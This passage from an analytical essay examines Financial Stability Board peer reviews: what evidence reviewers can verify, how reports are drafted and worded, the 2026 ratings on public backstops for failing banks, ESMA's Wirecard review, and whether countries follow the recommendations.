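Reviewers can check the rule by reading the law. To check how it is applied, they need inspection plans, staffing figures and records of warnings and fines, and preferably a sample of individual cases. To check a supervisor's judgement of a bank, they need to know what the supervisor knew at the time, and they need independent evidence about the bank, such as a second inspection. A supervisor can have good rules, carry out every inspection on schedule and still fail to see that a bank is in trouble.

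The same distinction between procedures and judgements would apply to an AI safety institute. Foreign reviewers who had read only its testing procedures could not tell whether it had correctly judged that a system had not reached a capability trigger.

Two FSB reviews, both older than the current Handbook, show the range of evidence reviewers can use. *Peer Review of the United Kingdom* (2013) covered the supervision of individual firms as one of its three topics. For *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013), the reviewers questioned both banks and supervisors.

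| | United Kingdom | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities that answered a questionnaire | The UK financial authorities | The authorities of FSB member jurisdictions |
| Firms that answered a questionnaire | None listed | 36 banks and broker-dealers |
| Conversations | UK authorities | Industry organisations; directors and chief risk officers at several of the firms |
| Evidence on rules | Legislation and published policy | Legislation, regulation and guidance |
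| Evidence on application | The authorities' account, with staffing figures | The accounts of supervisors and firms |
| Evidence on judgements about firms | A description of the rating system | Ratings by the firms' own supervisors |

### The British review

Seven officials from seven countries carried out the British review. They examined the Prudential Regulation Authority, a new subsidiary of the Bank of England that had begun work on 1 April 2013. The standards committee debated the draft on 15 July, three and a half months later. Even full access to the new authority's files would have given the team only a short record to examine, although the files of its predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, covered the whole financial crisis.

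The team could establish fairly easily what the law allowed. The old supervisor had no power to give orders to a holding company that owned a bank, so it had little influence when the bank was a small part of a larger group. The FSB describes how new legislation gave the authorities that power and when they could use it.

Most of the evidence on how supervision was applied came from the authority's own figures. It had assigned about 200 supervisors to the 20 or so firms whose failure would do the most damage (about ten per firm), another 200 to the next 70 to 80 firms, and about 150 to some 1,300 smaller ones (about one for every eight or nine firms). In an earlier FSB survey, members reported between 50 and 155 full-time staff for each systemically important institution.

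The reviewers acknowledged that the British numbers might look low beside that range, but called the right level of coverage "difficult to assess" and considered expertise and the "will to act" more important. They also found it unclear whether the authority had enough supervisors for the smaller firms, which it generally examined only when an automated alert flagged something unusual in their returns.

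The reviewers were probably right about supervisors' will to act, but staffing figures cannot measure it. They would have needed to see cases where a supervisor found a serious problem at a powerful bank and had to decide whether to confront its managers.

The authority's judgements about firms were even harder to check. It rated firms' closeness to failure on a five-stage scale, from stage 1 (low risk) to stage 5 (already in resolution or liquidation), and had recently rated every firm outside its lowest-impact category. The reviewers could describe the scale and the actions that went with each stage, but they could not tell from questionnaire answers and discussions with the authority whether a bank rated at stage 2 belonged at stage 4.

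The authority did not tell banks which stage they were at, because European Union disclosure rules could have forced a listed bank to publish it. It would have been at least as cautious about telling foreign officials. It planned to publish the number of firms at each stage, but reviewers could not tell from those totals whether it had rated any single firm correctly.

The FSB therefore left most of the testing to the British. It recommended periodic checks on whether supervisors used their risk assessment tools to make decisions, and it suggested industry surveys and special reviews. It also noted that the authority had an internal unit to examine the quality of supervision and that the Bank of England planned an audit. Internal auditors can open files that foreign reviewers cannot, but they work for the institution they are checking, and the FSB did not require them to publish their findings.

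### The review that questioned banks

Risk governance is how a bank's board, risk managers and auditors keep its risks within agreed limits. Boards that did not understand their banks' risks had contributed to the financial crisis, and the FSB wanted to know how much banks and supervisors had improved since.

The FSB's *Thematic review on risk governance* (2012), a questionnaire for national authorities, is dated 3 April and set a deadline of 11 May for replies. Each jurisdiction had to send one consolidated answer, and the FSB promised not to publish individual submissions. The promise made it easier for an authority to admit a weakness but prevented outsiders from comparing the answers with the FSB's conclusions.

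Many of the 36 questions were about rules, such as whether a bank's board had to approve its risk strategy, and whether that requirement came from legislation, regulation or supervisory guidance. Others were about how authorities applied the rules. Authorities had to explain how they determined that large firms had effective controls, whether the crisis had exposed weaknesses in their own oversight, and what they had done to make firms correct their failings. The FSB also wanted them to describe the firms' responses, if possible, in a way that respected national confidentiality rules.

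The 36 banks and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves) answered a very similar questionnaire. FSB members had chosen them as significant for the review, so they were not a random sample.

With answers from both sides, the team could compare what supervisors required with what banks did. It found that the best practices at many banks were ahead of national guidance, which would have been hard to discover from the supervisors' answers alone. It also found that supervisors in several jurisdictions met banks' boards only once a year or when a need arose, which is useful, if unfavourable, evidence of how they actually supervised. But the banks' answers could be vague too. Many reported that their chief risk officer had access to the board, and the FSB considered it unclear how this worked in practice.

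The FSB also asked supervisors to rate the banks they supervise in seven areas, using criteria the review team wrote. The table gives the share of banks that supervisors judged to have met or exceeded all the criteria.

| Area | All firms | Advanced economies | Emerging and developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to risk governance | 67% | 76% | 45% |
| Responsibilities of the board | 78% | 84% | 64% |
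| Responsibilities of the risk committee | 53% | 52% | 55% |
| Governance of the board and risk committee | 58% | 64% | 45% |
| Information for the board and risk committee | 58% | 60% | 55% |
| Risk management function | 53% | 60% | 36% |
| Independent assessment of risk governance | 67% | 72% | 55% |

The percentages fit a sample of 25 firms in advanced economies and 11 in emerging and developing ones. The FSB called for immediate attention to risk management in the second group, where nearly 65% of firms fell short. That is seven firms, so rating one of them differently would have moved the figure by nine percentage points.

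The ratings came from the banks' own supervisors, which is a bigger weakness than the size of the sample. A supervisor who gives a bank low marks also reveals that years of supervision have not yet solved the problem, so supervisors have some temptation to be generous. Many seem to have resisted it, since they found that nearly half of the firms fell short in two areas. Still, the method the FSB describes included no independent inspection of the banks, so it could not establish whether a bank with full marks deserved them.

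The supervisors also checked whether their banks' questionnaire answers were accurate and complete. This would have discouraged banks from making false claims, such as reporting a risk committee they did not have. It also meant that supervisors would read any complaints their banks made about them in the questionnaire.

The FSB was fairly open about the exercise's limits. The highest marks were for defining the board's responsibilities, which the FSB described as comparatively easy to improve. It also said supervisors needed to do more to assess whether boards' oversight worked. A bank can add duties to its board's charter without making the directors more willing to challenge the chief executive.

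Reviewers could have tested the ratings without reading every bank's file. A supervisor from another country could have rated a few of the same banks, to see how much the ratings depended on who gave them. For some questions, reviewers can also compare results directly, as the Basel Committee has done by having banks run identical test portfolios through their own models.

### Gaps in the recent evidence

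The 2025 reviews of Spain and the Netherlands relied on much the same kind of evidence as the British review twelve years earlier. In both, the FSB based its conclusions on the financial authorities' questionnaire answers, supplemented by discussions with them and the debate in the standards committee. The information dated from July 2025, four months before publication.

Some of the wording shows how little the reviewers could establish for themselves. In the report on Spain, the FSB says there "do not appear to be" national playbooks setting out who does what in a cyber crisis. It should be relatively easy to find out whether such playbooks exist, but they would also involve security agencies outside finance, and only the financial authorities had answered the questionnaire.

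Both reviews also lacked complete data on financial firms' technology suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, provides for registers of firms' contracts with these suppliers. Complete registers would show whether many banks depend on the same supplier, whose failure could disrupt them all at once. The registers were still incomplete, so the FSB could only recommend that the Spanish and Dutch authorities analyse this risk once the data improved.

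Some of the Dutch evidence was old. The FSB reports that banks' losses from cyber incidents doubled between 2018 and 2020, and it cites a Dutch central bank report from October 2023 for the later increase in attacks. For other points, it openly relies on the opinions of the authorities under review, including their concern that people working from home were more likely to neglect basic security.

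The evidence tends to be stronger when reviewers examine only rules. A&O Shearman's *FSB and IOSCO publish reports on implementation of global crypto-asset regulatory frameworks* (2025) summarises the thematic review of crypto-assets, which describes the position as of August 2025. The reviewers found that even finished national rules matched the FSB's recommendations only to a limited extent. They could reach that critical finding by comparing texts, without seeing files on any firm.

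In the 2026 review of public backstops, reviewers may have had little to examine beyond the law and the funding arrangements, because there is seldom a recent case to study.

Country reports also contain information that the reviewers do not evaluate. An annex lists the jurisdiction's progress on other G20 reforms, which the jurisdiction reports itself under the FSB's rules. In the introduction to the Spanish report, the FSB states that Spain has implemented all but one of the reforms it monitors, and refers readers to the annex for details. A reader could easily mistake the annex for a finding by the review team. The FSB also dates the annex to July 2025 in the introduction and to November 2024 in the table of contents, and the Dutch report contains the same discrepancy.

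## How a report is drafted, approved and published, and how candid it is

A report's text can change at every step between the Secretariat's first draft and the Plenary's approval, and the public sees only the final version.

### From first draft to final text

The FSB's Handbook sets a standard format for peer review reports. The main text runs to about 15 pages for a country review and no more than about 25 for a thematic one. After a summary, the report describes what the authorities have achieved and where they lag, then ends with recommendations in order of priority, "with timelines where possible".

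The FSB also asks reviewers to distinguish, "where appropriate", between weaknesses caused by a lack of resources or legal powers and those caused by unwillingness to act. A finding that a supervisor had the power to act and chose not to could be among the most embarrassing in a report. But the words "where appropriate" let reviewers avoid making the distinction.

The reviewed authority gets the draft before the standards committee does, and can correct factual errors and comment on the analysis. In a thematic review, every participating jurisdiction may correct facts, and the FSB invites any jurisdiction named in the draft to respond.

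An authority can probably soften a report most easily during this early exchange. Suppose a draft stated that a supervisor had failed to inspect its mid-sized banks for two years. The authority might reply that it had in fact inspected three of them, and the Secretariat might then write that inspections "could be more regular". The new sentence would be accurate but would hide how rarely inspectors came, and the committee might never learn of the first version.

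Committee members receive the draft at least two weeks before they meet, and the FSB encourages them to send comments in advance. The team leader presents the report. The country under review attends even if it has no seat on the committee, and it may bring a larger delegation than usual. Before the discussion begins, its delegation comments on the report and explains how the country will respond to the recommendations.

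The FSB regards this debate as the substantive peer review and the team's work as preparation for it. But the other members are at a disadvantage because they have had two weeks with a short document about a foreign system that the delegation under review runs. A member that wants to defend a harsh sentence in the document will usually have to rely on the team.

The Secretariat revises the report to reflect the committee's consensus and sends it round again for approval. It then goes to the Plenary, where every FSB member can propose changes.

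The Plenary also decides by consensus, which the FSB distinguishes from unanimity. Members consider all views and look for compromises, but no single jurisdiction can block a decision that a clear majority supports. A country therefore cannot veto the report on itself. It still has some influence, because members who could overrule its objections may prefer to compromise on the wording.

The rule offers less protection in a thematic review, where many members may share the same weakness. The FSB does not set a number for a clear majority, but if half the members disliked a finding, the other half would not be a clear majority.

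### Deletions and the right of reply

A jurisdiction can ask the FSB to remove highly market-sensitive information before publication. The standards committee sets the criteria, its chair makes a recommendation and the Plenary decides. The FSB allows no other deletions at this stage, and it specifically rules out removing information that is already public or only politically sensitive.

The ground for deletion, market sensitivity, is narrow, but it could cover some of the most serious findings. The FSB's examples of market-sensitive information are vulnerabilities in a banking system and confidential supervisory material. A finding that a supervisor had overlooked heavy losses at a large bank would involve both. The rule applies only to deletions from a finished report, so it does not prevent the Secretariat from rewording a passage earlier.

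An authority that still disagrees can have its reply printed in the report. The FSB wants these replies to be concise and to focus on major disagreements. This is sensible because the authority can object publicly without stopping publication, and readers can weigh both accounts. A report with a sharp reply is also more likely to contain a finding that is damaging to the authority.

The FSB publishes the report immediately after the Plenary approves it, with a press release on the main findings. The committee's chair formally sends country reports to the IMF and, where appropriate, the World Bank. The chair or the team leader may also give speeches and press conferences.

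The remaining restriction, which the FSB states in the Handbook, is that a review "will not conduct assessments or assign assessment grades", although the report will include an evaluation. The FSB's reason is that the IMF and the World Bank already have well-developed ways of grading countries. Reviewers in both country and thematic reviews should instead report progress and recommend improvements.

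FSB peer reviews do not give grades, so readers have to judge how serious a finding is from its wording.

### The wording of country reviews

The FSB's summaries of its five latest country reviews are polite. The table, drawn from the FSB's *Peer Reviews* page, lists each report's headline and the recommendations in its summary.

| Jurisdiction and topic | Headline | Recommendations in the summary |
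|---|---|---|
| Brazil, investment funds | Notes significant progress | None |
| France, crypto-assets | Notes significant progress | Unspecified steps to strengthen the framework further |
| Spain, cyber resilience | Recommends that Spain "further enhance" it | Develop a comprehensive picture of threats; use best practices; establish a national analysis of firms' technology suppliers and a single national channel for reporting incidents |
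| Netherlands, cyber resilience | Encourages the country to "continue strengthening" it | Review information sharing regularly; promote wider testing; establish a national analysis of risks from outside suppliers |
| Türkiye, crypto-assets | Recommends that Türkiye "further strengthens" its framework | Put a system for monitoring financial stability into operation; establish a regime for stablecoins; strengthen supervision and enforcement; promote cross-border cooperation |

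Every headline either praises progress or implies the country is already on the right path. None of the summaries gives a deadline or explains why a weakness arose. They are addressed to "Türkiye" or "Dutch authorities", so a reader can't tell which agency should act.

The verbs in the FSB's recommendations are more informative than the headlines. When the FSB tells a country to "establish" something, the country presumably lacks it. "Operationalise", which the FSB used for Türkiye's monitoring framework, suggests that something exists on paper but does not yet work. "Promote" and "regularly review" are milder and may mean only that an existing practice could be better.

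The clearest mismatch is in the summary of Türkiye's report, which the FSB dates 11 November 2026. In the headline, the FSB recommends that Türkiye further strengthen its framework for crypto-assets and stablecoins, but it then tells Türkiye to establish a regime for stablecoins. The headline implies that such a regime already exists, and it would have been clearer to say that Türkiye has none. Stablecoins matter for financial stability because their holders may all demand their money back at once, as in a bank run.

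The full reports on Spain and the Netherlands are more specific than their summaries. In the Spanish report, the FSB named the securities regulator and told it to plan regular on-site inspections. This is perhaps its sharpest criticism of Spain, because an authority that does not regularly visit firms depends on what they choose to report. But the FSB phrased it as advice for the future and did not judge the regulator's past supervision.

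The most serious gap for the Netherlands seems to be the lack of a national analysis of outside suppliers, which Spain also lacked. The FSB attributed this gap in both countries to incomplete European registers, which put little blame on either national authority.

The Swiss review of February 2024 followed the collapse of Credit Suisse. The FSB acknowledged progress in the Swiss regime for very large banks, but recommended that Switzerland give FINMA more resources and stronger powers to intervene early, and that it establish a public backstop.

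These criticisms were substantial and identified the authority concerned, but FINMA could welcome them. In its own report on Credit Suisse, published in December 2023, it had asked for stronger legal powers. A recommendation for more powers is addressed mainly to parliament, and it leaves open the more awkward question of how well the supervisor used the powers it already had.

A finding that the authority had already made itself is weak evidence that peers are willing to say unwelcome things. A supervisor may well need new powers, though, and the FSB shouldn't withhold good advice because the recipient agrees with it.

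### Crypto-assets: naming jurisdictions without grading them

Thematic reviews make comparisons that are hard to hide behind polite wording. In the crypto-asset review of October 2025, the FSB placed named jurisdictions at different stages of progress. Payment Expert's *FSB warns ‘global’ crypto oversight is still local* (2025) gives the totals for rules that address risks to financial stability:

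- 11 jurisdictions, or 39%, had finished their rules;
- 8 (29%) were consulting on them or completing them;
- 3 (11%) had partial rules;
- 6 (21%) were at an early stage.

Two years after the FSB issued its recommendations, 17 of the 28 had not finished. Payment Expert reports that the review also found that authorities depended on cooperation agreements designed for older markets. This is a significant weakness because a firm in this business can serve customers in one country from an office in another.

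The FSB's general conclusion was firmer than anything in its headlines about single countries. The FSB warned in its press release that gaps and inconsistencies "could pose risks to financial stability", according to PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Board Urges Global Consistency in Crypto-Asset Regulation*. That criticism applied to the membership as a whole rather than to any one authority.

The table of stages exposed individual jurisdictions by showing how far each had got in making rules, but it did not grade the quality of those rules.

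### Bank backstops: ratings by name

A year later the FSB went further and rated 19 jurisdictions by name on how well they comply with its standard, in its *Thematic review on public sector backstop funding mechanisms*, published on 9 October 2026.

Colliander (2026) reported in *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg*, an article for the Swedish news site Realtid, that only the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Hong Kong met the standard in full. The FSB rated the European Union's banking union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest rating. Türkiye, China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland received the same rating. Under the banking union, common European bodies supervise the euro area's large banks and deal with their failure.

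The FSB describes progress as uneven and incomplete, in a passage quoted by the Russian state-owned news agency ПРАЙМ in *Большинство стран G20 потенциально не готовы к банковскому кризису* (2026). About a fifth of the FSB's member jurisdictions fully meet the standard, and about half have material shortcomings. Fewer than half have a clearly defined mechanism that could provide enough cash in time.

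The four jurisdictions in full compliance are about a fifth of the 19, and "about half" would be nine or ten. If Colliander's list of six is complete, three or four others presumably got the lowest rating.

The FSB has 24 member countries and jurisdictions, and five of them (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) belong to the banking union. Counting those five as one leaves 20 rather than 19, so the FSB seems to have left one member unrated.

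In *Q&A*, a Risk.net interview with John Schindler, the FSB's secretary general, Wood (2026) writes that China and the EU received a "failing grade". This is reasonable shorthand, but the FSB's term is "materially non-compliant", and the rating applies to the banking union, which excludes some EU countries.

The FSB also rated individual parts of the standard. The table combines the ratings for mainland China given in Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, with Colliander's description of those for the banking union and Türkiye. "Fails" is Colliander's summary of the Turkish ratings, and moral hazard is the temptation to take more risk when somebody else will bear the losses.

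| | Banking union | Mainland China | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Materially non-compliant | Materially non-compliant | Materially non-compliant |
| Credible funding | Main weakness | Materially non-compliant | Fails |
| Recovering losses of public money | Highest rating | Largely compliant | Fails |
| Guarding against moral hazard | Highest rating | Materially non-compliant | Fails |

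Three rather different systems thus received the same overall rating. Europe has good rules for using its money but may not have enough of it, while China has problems with both the rules and the amount. A finance minister who read only the overall ratings would miss these differences, which is a reason to publish the component ratings too.

The European finding is much more direct than the language of the country reviews. As Colliander reports it, the FSB found that the Single Resolution Fund, the banking union's common fund for failing banks, has no prepared way to get public money beyond what it already holds. The fund may borrow on the markets, but it would be issuing bonds without a credit rating and only in the middle of a crisis, so nobody can assume that it could raise enough money fast enough.

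The finding is specific about the institution, what would go wrong and why, and a reader can check it. The fund held a little over €81 billion at the end of 2025, while the Nordic bank Nordea had a balance sheet of €712 billion, almost nine times as much. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a failing bank does not need to replace its whole balance sheet, and its owners and creditors take losses first. But the fund might have to support more than one bank at once.

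Euro countries have agreed on a partial remedy, under which the European Stability Mechanism, their rescue fund, could lend the resolution fund up to €68 billion. Every euro country has to ratify the change, and Italy has not done so. The FSB counted only mechanisms already in law, so this credit line did not improve the rating.

The findings on China are similarly concrete. According to Caixin, the FSB found that neither China's deposit insurance fund nor its financial stability fund had reached its target size. The authorities had also not finished the practical arrangements for the central bank to lend to the deposit insurance fund.

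The FSB also acknowledged that the ratings do not account for banks with large flows of money in foreign currencies, which their own central bank cannot create. For example, about half of Nordea's reserve of cash and easily sold assets is in Nordic currencies other than the euro, so the European Central Bank could only partly help it.

Soledad Núñez, deputy governor of the Bank of Spain, chaired the review and said that further work was urgently needed. Her team gave a poor rating to the banking union, to which Spain belongs. The Plenary approved the report with the ratings included, even though the second-lowest rating covered ten of the FSB's 24 member countries and jurisdictions.

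This is the best evidence so far that FSB peers can be blunt with one another, but it is limited. European financial officials had wanted the missing credit line for years and the Italian parliament was the obstacle, so a bad rating was useful to many of them. The Chinese and Turkish authorities had less obvious reasons to welcome their bad ratings, but the FSB published those as well.

### How the ratings fit the rule against grades

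A rating of "materially non-compliant" on a formal scale is a grade in any ordinary sense of the word, and the Handbook's rule against grades covers thematic reviews. If the 2017 edition still applies, as it seems to, the FSB departed from its own guidelines.

Under the Handbook, peer reviews do not conduct assessments, yet the FSB began to describe one as an assessment before the report came out. In its terms of reference of 23 February, *Thematic Peer Review on Public Sector Backstop Funding Mechanisms* (2026), the FSB cited the Handbook and promised to "evaluate" members' progress and adherence. But on its list of peer review reports, it said the aim was to "assess" them. It then headlined its October press release "FSB report assesses jurisdictions on public sector backstops".

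The FSB could argue that the ratings break the wording of the rule against grading but are consistent with its purpose, which is to avoid duplication. It left grading to the IMF and the World Bank because they already did it, so the ban makes little sense if nobody else is grading the same thing across the membership. The FSB also wants thematic reviews to use existing assessment methods where possible.

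The policy could also change. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, has said that the FSB is strengthening its monitoring and peer reviews, according to FindKnowDo's *FSB Chair Calls for Full Implementation of Global Financial Reforms*. He also complained that members had not carried out agreed reforms fully, on time or consistently. Ratings would be an obvious way to put more pressure on members, although he did not mention ratings in those remarks.

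One set of ratings does not establish a new practice. A month later, the FSB published its country review of Türkiye in the old style, without grades. It had just rated Türkiye's bank backstop as materially non-compliant, but in the country review it encouraged Türkiye to "further strengthen" its crypto-asset rules. Türkiye may have done better on crypto-assets, but this is much harder to tell without a grade.

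Grades are also easy for news outlets to report, because journalists don't have to interpret the difference between "enhance" and "establish". Within three days of publication, a Swedish outlet had reported that Europe's crisis fund had the same overall rating as Türkiye, and a Chinese one had reported how China had done.

### What a harsher review looks like: Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash on its books probably did not exist. The European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to examine how the German authorities had checked the company's accounts. ESMA published its *Fast Track Peer Review* in November, just over four months after the collapse.

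ESMA reviewed BaFin and the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private organisation that examined company accounts on the state's behalf. It found deficiencies in how both bodies monitored the market and in FREP's examination of Wirecard, including a lack of professional scepticism.

ESMA also questioned whether BaFin was independent enough. BaFin reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail, sometimes before it acted, that ESMA saw a heightened risk of political influence. BaFin also lacked information about its employees' shareholdings, which raised doubts about its controls on conflicts of interest. Because these findings were about BaFin's own conduct, it had very little reason to welcome them, whereas a supervisor might welcome a call for more staff or stronger powers.

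The FSB published its second review of Germany in July 2020, weeks after Wirecard failed, but the report did not cover how the authorities policed company accounts. The FSB had started the review in 2019, so the subject was settled before the collapse. It would be unfair to call the omission a lack of candour, but a reader would have learned nothing from the report about the biggest failure of German financial supervision in years.

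ESMA carries out peer reviews under an EU regulation, and national authorities must make every effort to comply with the guidelines it used to judge BaFin and FREP. The FSB's Charter, by contrast, creates no legal obligations. ESMA also had a request from the Commission and a specific case to investigate, so it could compare what the authorities knew about Wirecard with what they did.

The FSB's Swiss review is a fairer comparison with ESMA's Wirecard review than the FSB's German one, because it also followed a scandal. Public failure makes candour easier, as the authority's reputation has already suffered and reviewers can hardly report that all is well. Yet the FSB concentrated on the powers and resources the Swiss supervisor should have in future, while ESMA examined how the German bodies had handled one company. This is partly because they were asked to do different things. A reviewer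 asked to assess a country's regime can write an honest report without deciding whether its supervisor did the job properly.

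## Whether recommendations are followed

After the FSB publishes a country review, it relies mainly on the country to report its progress on the recommendations. If the country falls behind, the other members can write to it, question it and criticise it in public, but they cannot penalise it.

### The follow-up procedure

One to two years after a country review, the jurisdiction sends the standards committee a short note on its progress with the recommendations. The FSB's Handbook provides for "reassessments as necessary" but sets out no routine way of checking the note, such as a new team or a second visit. Committee members can question what the country tells them, but by then the reviewers who know the country best have normally disbanded.

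Under this timetable, Switzerland's note on its February 2024 review was due by February 2026, and Spain and the Netherlands have until November 2027 to send theirs. The FSB schedules nothing further until the next country review, when the standard questionnaire includes a question on what the authorities have done about earlier peer review recommendations. Reports are about nine and a half years apart on average, so that question comes seven or eight years after the note, by which time the officials who accepted the recommendations may well have left.

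The Secretariat writes the update for a thematic review, also after one to two years. It gathers information from jurisdictions, standard-setting bodies and sometimes the FSB's other monitoring work. This is somewhat better because the Secretariat has no national record to defend, but it still depends heavily on what jurisdictions tell it. Its update on public backstops is due between October 2027 and October 2028.

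If a country asks for help, the FSB Secretariat also looks for training or technical assistance that other members could provide. A review team can flag a problem for the next FSAP, and the country can ask the IMF and the World Bank to cover it. An FSAP team could examine the problem more thoroughly than the authors of a progress note would, but an authority that has done little has no reason to ask for that scrutiny.

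The Handbook requires the FSB to publish the review but not the progress notes, so the public is entitled to read what the FSB recommended but not what the country later said it had done. An annex to the FSB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers implementation by jurisdiction. It helps readers follow the main international reforms, but many peer review recommendations concern smaller matters, such as a regulator's inspection plans.

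### What happens when a country falls behind

The standards committee can propose "exceptional measures" against a member that is slow to act, and the Plenary decides whether to use them. The FSB wants to apply them gradually and gives three examples:

- a letter from the FSB's chair setting out the Plenary's concerns;
- a discussion between the Plenary and the member;
- publication of the Plenary's concerns on the FSB's website.

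The member would not lose money or its seat under any of these measures. The consensus rule for peer reviews presumably applies to them too, so the member could not block them alone.

The FSB's Handbook does not specify how late a member must be before it receives a letter. It leaves the committee to agree on the timing and conditions beforehand, so that members are treated consistently. Without clear conditions, somebody has to propose singling out a colleague when many other members are also late, as they were with their crypto-asset rules.

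Outsiders can count on seeing only the last of the three measures, publishing concerns, because the FSB has no duty to disclose a letter or a private discussion. If it has published no concerns about a country, its members may never have applied any pressure, or they may have applied it privately and succeeded. These possibilities have opposite implications for how well the programme works. The FSB could help outsiders tell them apart by reporting each year how many letters it sent, without naming the recipients.

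The backstop review also did not follow the order of these measures. In October 2026, the FSB published poor ratings for named jurisdictions, so they first faced the kind of publicity that the Handbook lists last. A confidential letter sent afterwards would be milder than the measure already taken.

### Four recommendations and what became of them

A second review often reveals little about whether the country followed the recommendations of the first, because the FSB tends to choose a new topic.

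The table tracks one recommendation from each of the 2013 reviews of the United Kingdom and the United States, and two from the 2024 review of Switzerland.

| Recommendation | What happened next | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2013: check whether supervisors use their risk assessments in decisions | The FSB chose a different topic for its 2021 review | The authority already had a unit examining the quality of supervision, and the Bank of England planned an audit |
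| United States, 2013: make insurance regulation more uniform, with a larger federal role | The states remain the main insurance supervisors | A larger federal role depended on Congress, and state insurance commissioners opposed it |
| Switzerland, 2024: establish a public backstop | The FSB rated Switzerland materially non-compliant in October 2026 | The government had already sent parliament a bill in September 2023 |
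| Switzerland, 2024: give FINMA more resources and stronger powers to intervene early | The government proposed stronger powers in April 2024 | Credit Suisse had collapsed, and FINMA had asked for stronger powers in December 2023 |

None of the four is a clear success for peer review. In the British case, a reader would need evidence from inside the Bank of England to know whether the checks took place and changed anything.

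The recommendation to the United States called for the largest change. The states have long supervised insurance, and the Federal Insurance Office, which Congress created in 2010, monitors the industry without regulating it. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission represent the United States in the FSB, but their officials could not have carried out the recommendation themselves even if they had fully agreed with it.

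The Swiss government announced its plan for a public backstop in March 2022, a year before Credit Suisse collapsed. During the rescue in March 2023 it created one under emergency law, and that September it sent parliament a bill for a permanent version. The FSB's recommendation on the backstop came in February 2024. If parliament passes the law, the FSB will be able to record the recommendation as carried out, although the government had been working on the backstop for almost two years before the report.

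The recommendation could still have helped, because supporters of a bill can tell parliament that foreign experts consider it necessary, which might win over a few undecided members. But 32 months after the report, Switzerland had one of the lower ratings in the backstop review, so any such help had not been enough.

The government would very probably have proposed strengthening FINMA's powers even without the FSB. The proposal came less than two months after the FSB report, but it was part of a broad package that the government had been preparing since the collapse.

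### Bank resolution, reviewed repeatedly

Resolution is the process of restructuring or winding down a failing bank without a disorderly bankruptcy. The FSB adopted its resolution standard, the *Key Attributes*, in 2011 and held thematic reviews of members' progress in 2013 and 2016, well before the backstop review of 2026. Because the FSB reviewed progress against the same standard each time, its findings can be compared over a longer period than those of most country reviews.

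| Date | What the FSB found |
|---|---|
| April 2013 | Some members had passed major reforms, but many had much left to do |
| March 2016 | Only some members, mainly those that were home to the largest global banks, had a comprehensive set of powers for banks |
| January 2026 | Most jurisdictions had aligned their regimes with the standard, but funding and bail-in remained difficult |
| October 2026 | Four of the 19 jurisdictions rated on public backstops met that part of the standard in full |

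A bail-in makes a failing bank's creditors absorb losses by cancelling some of what the bank owes them or converting it into shares. In the January 2026 entry, the FSB reported particular problems with cross-border bail-ins. It also found continued progress in planning for the failure of 29 global banks and 14 clearing houses.

Members have clearly made progress since 2013, especially in passing laws, but they have been much slower to arrange funding. The FSB issued guidance on temporary funding for failing global banks in 2016, and ten years later most of the jurisdictions it rated still fell short. The October 2026 figure doesn't indicate that members went backwards after January, because it covers only one part of the standard.

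European Union law explains much of the progress between the first two reviews. In 2014 the EU adopted a directive requiring member states to give their authorities a common set of powers over failing banks. Member states had to apply its bail-in rules by January 2016, two months before the FSB published its second review. Governments could be taken to court for ignoring the directive, but they risked at most embarrassment for ignoring the FSB.

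But the directive also drew on the FSB's standard, so the FSB may have had considerable influence by writing the *Key Attributes*, even if its reviews added little. A good standard can spread through EU law, IMF advice or imitation without anyone reviewing it, so when the FSB cites the spread of a reform as a success, that doesn't by itself show that its reviews helped.

### Why compliance does not prove that a review worked

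Suppose a country receives ten recommendations and has carried out eight of them two years later, an apparent success rate of 80%. If the government had already drafted laws covering five of the eight before the reviewers arrived, and a new EU law required two more, the review could have caused at most one of the eight changes, although it might have hastened some of the others.

The way the FSB selects countries makes this problem worse. It schedules some reviews partly because a country is about to reform its rules anyway. Comparing these countries with ones that have no reform under way would make the reviews look more effective than they are.

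Peer review recommendations also overlap with those from an FSAP. The reviewers may repeat IMF advice that a country has not followed, often only a year or two after the FSAP. If a supervisor hires more inspectors after both, nobody can tell from the timing whether the FSAP or the peer review led to the hiring.

The reviewed authority can also influence the recommendations when it comments on the draft. It has good reason to favour those that match its existing plans, since it can then report success in its progress note. Vague advice makes success similarly easy to report, because a country told to "regularly review" its information sharing can comply by holding a meeting.

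However, such figures can also leave out some of what reviews achieve. An authority may fix a weakness when it learns that reviewers are coming, so the problem never appears in the report. A review can bring forward a reform that would otherwise have taken another five years. A recommendation that a government rejects may become useful after a crisis, when ministers need a ready-made proposal.

To get better evidence, researchers could first use the dates of bills, budgets and internal plans to establish what an authority had decided before the review. They could then ask officials which recommendations changed a decision and check the answers against documents from the time. They could also compare countries that the FSB has reviewed on a topic with similar countries it has not yet reviewed. The second round offers some opportunity for this because half of the member countries and jurisdictions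 are still waiting for a second report. But researchers would need to separate the review's effect from that of the FSAP before it, and with so few countries, they could detect only a large effect.

### The FSB's own verdict

In its interim report of October 2025, the FSB concluded that, despite active monitoring, members had not fully achieved "full, timely and consistent implementation" of the G20 reforms, and added, "We should ask ourselves why." It credited the monitoring with raising awareness and drawing attention to the importance of the reforms, a modest claim after 15 years of work.

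Progress varied widely between reforms.

| Reform | Progress | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Basel III, the international rules on banks' capital and liquidity | Incomplete | Delays and differences between jurisdictions |
| Resolution of failing firms | Significant progress | Funding, legal powers and practical preparations for bail-in; insurers and other firms outside banking |
| Pay at financial firms | Banks relatively advanced | Insurers and asset managers |
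| Investment funds and other non-bank finance | Significant but uneven | Funds that promise quick withdrawals but hold assets they cannot sell quickly; data on lending of securities |
| Derivatives traded outside exchanges | Largely complete | Use of the data that firms report |
| Other reforms after the 2008 crisis | Well advanced | A common identification code for firms; oversight of commodity markets |

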